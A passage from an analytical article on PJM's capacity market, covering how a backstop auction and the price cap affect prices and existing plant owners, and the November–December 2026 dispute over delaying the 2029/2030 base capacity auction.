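Under the price cap, added supply could have no effect on the price. Adding 6,831 MW to the July auction would have raised supply to 100% of the requirement, where the demand curve gives a price of $444, still above the $325 cap. PJM would have needed about another 1,600 MW before the price fell.

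The effect would be large once the collar expires. If the region were as short of capacity in 2030/2031 as it was in July, the same purchase would lower the price from $555 to $444 per megawatt-day. Customers would save about $4.5 billion a year, even after paying for the extra capacity, and the backstop charge would be $277 million. Owners of existing plants would lose $111 a day on every megawatt they sold. Constellation, Vistra and Talen sold almost 40,000 MW between them in July, so together they would lose about $1.6 billion a year.

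Even a small purchase can change the price when supply is close to the requirement. If lower forecasts had reduced the July shortfall to 630 MW, buying those 630 MW would have cut the uncapped price from about $494 to $444.

In 2011, when New Jersey and Maryland planned long contracts for new plants, a group of PJM power producers complained to FERC that subsidized plants would offer below their true cost and lower the price for everyone. FERC responded by tightening a rule that sets a minimum offer for some new plants. PJM's backstop instead requires the lowest possible offer.

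Any new plant lowers the price for its competitors, so the owners' loss alone is not a good reason to reject the plan. Their better argument is about risk. A developer without a contract would hesitate to build if it expected the new plant to depress the price too far, but a backstop winner can ignore this danger because customers make up the difference. Existing plants then bear the consequences of PJM's investment decision and receive $444 for the same service that can earn a new plant $555 or more.

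### Does each intervention invite the next?

Lower prices can also discourage developers from building the plants PJM will need after the backstop. For example, a developer that needs $480 per MW-day to build a gas plant might go ahead without a contract if it expected an annual auction price of $555, but would wait for another contract if it expected backstop plants to lower the price to $444. PJM would then be short of capacity again, giving politicians a reason to demand a second backstop.

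Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy, who called this a doom loop, doubts that PJM can treat the auction as a one-off. "It's hard to see how we can return to normal after this," she said. She also said new plants need "significantly more" than $325 to be viable, which suggests that the cap may already be pushing developers toward contracts.

Analysts at Jefferies think PJM will eventually redesign the annual auction to pay existing plants little more than their operating costs, resulting in "materially lower prices". Owners who expect this have less reason to spend money keeping old plants reliable.

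PJM's forecast also suggests that one purchase is unlikely to be enough. Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, reported that PJM thinks data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038, about ten times the full backstop target. If private contracts do not cover most of that growth, PJM will be asked to hold another backstop auction.

The industry disagrees about whether there is private investment to discourage. The Electric Power Supply Association, which represents independent producers, says producers have responded to higher prices with "tens of gigawatts" of projects that are delayed by permits, connection studies and uncertain policy. The Edison Electric Institute, whose members are investor-owned utilities, says the existing market rewards plant owners without attracting enough supply. Both groups have money at stake, because producers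 want high market prices and some utilities, including Exelon, want permission to build their own plants.

The July auction results fit the utilities' account a little better, because new capacity and upgrades came to only 525 MW. Demand response, which needs far less construction than a gas plant, fell by 277 MW despite the high price. But the auction had a price cap and a short lead time, so it was a poor test of how much capacity an uncapped market could attract.

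In *The capacity market crisis is a design problem*, Atlantic Council analysts Greene and Willey (2026) blame the price spikes on too much reliance on short-term prices rather than on a failure of competition. On that view, PJM could end the cycle by making long-term contracts a normal part of the market. The backstop does introduce long-term contracts, but PJM chooses the quantity and other customers guarantee payment. Contracts that buyers sign at their own risk would crowd out less private investment.

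### The dispute over the December 2026 auction

The argument over data center demand became urgent in November because PJM had scheduled its next annual auction for 9 to 15 December. That auction covers 2029/2030 and has a price cap of $337.83 and a floor of $181.91.

On 18 November, state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its base capacity auction, and the market monitor supported a delay. They argued that going ahead would threaten reliability and cost customers billions of dollars, and they wanted PJM to remove data centers from the forecast first (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

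The monitor estimates that the current forecast will add $5 billion to $10 billion in costs tied to data centers. The top of that range looks too high if the price floor stays in place. The capacity PJM bought in July would cost $7.9 billion less at the floor than at the cap. To save $10 billion, PJM would also have to buy much less capacity or drop the floor, as the monitor proposed in June.

PJM's board refused on 25 November. Conboy wrote that the date had been public since November 2024 and that changing it days before bidding "would be disruptive to the markets as a whole". Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) reported that she pointed to the price cap as protection for customers. The board also said only FERC could postpone the auction.

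Two days later, the consumer advocates of Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, Ohio and Pennsylvania filed a complaint with FERC. They asked it to delay the auction, remove large data centers from the forecast, and have PJM buy capacity for them separately. They wanted to keep the same price limits for the later auction. Governor Moore's office backed the advocates.

PJM replied on 30 November that this was a "sweeping change" which FERC could not reasonably settle in an emergency proceeding. It also argued that uncertainty about data centers was no different from the other uncertainties in its forecasts. That comparison is weak because data center demand can change by 1,000 MW when one company loses a tenant, which rarely happens with household demand. Credit analysts at Morningstar DBRS had also already noted that some major projects were being cancelled because of local opposition.

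PJM's position is harder to defend because it plans to recalculate the backstop target in 2027 with newer information, yet it fixed the parameters for the December auction before its next forecast comes out in January. If data center demand turns out lower, PJM may buy less in the backstop while customers pay a 2029/2030 price based on the older forecast. PJM can adjust the quantity in its smaller follow-up auctions, but that would not change the price set in December.

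The advocates also reasonably point out that holding the auction some months later would still leave about two years before June 2029, more time than PJM allowed in its last two auctions. But power producers and buyers had planned around the December date, and another delay would add to the uncertainty that investors already complain about.

The advocates asked FERC to act by 8 December because a delay after the results would help them little, and because the 2024 court ruling against changing an auction's rules after the fact would make a rerun or refunds difficult.

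FERC instead gave the parties until 17 December to respond to the complaint, two days after bidding is due to close. It turned down the advocates' request for a shorter deadline and PJM's request for a longer one. As of 4 December it had not ruled on the delay, so the auction was still on schedule, with results due on 22 December.
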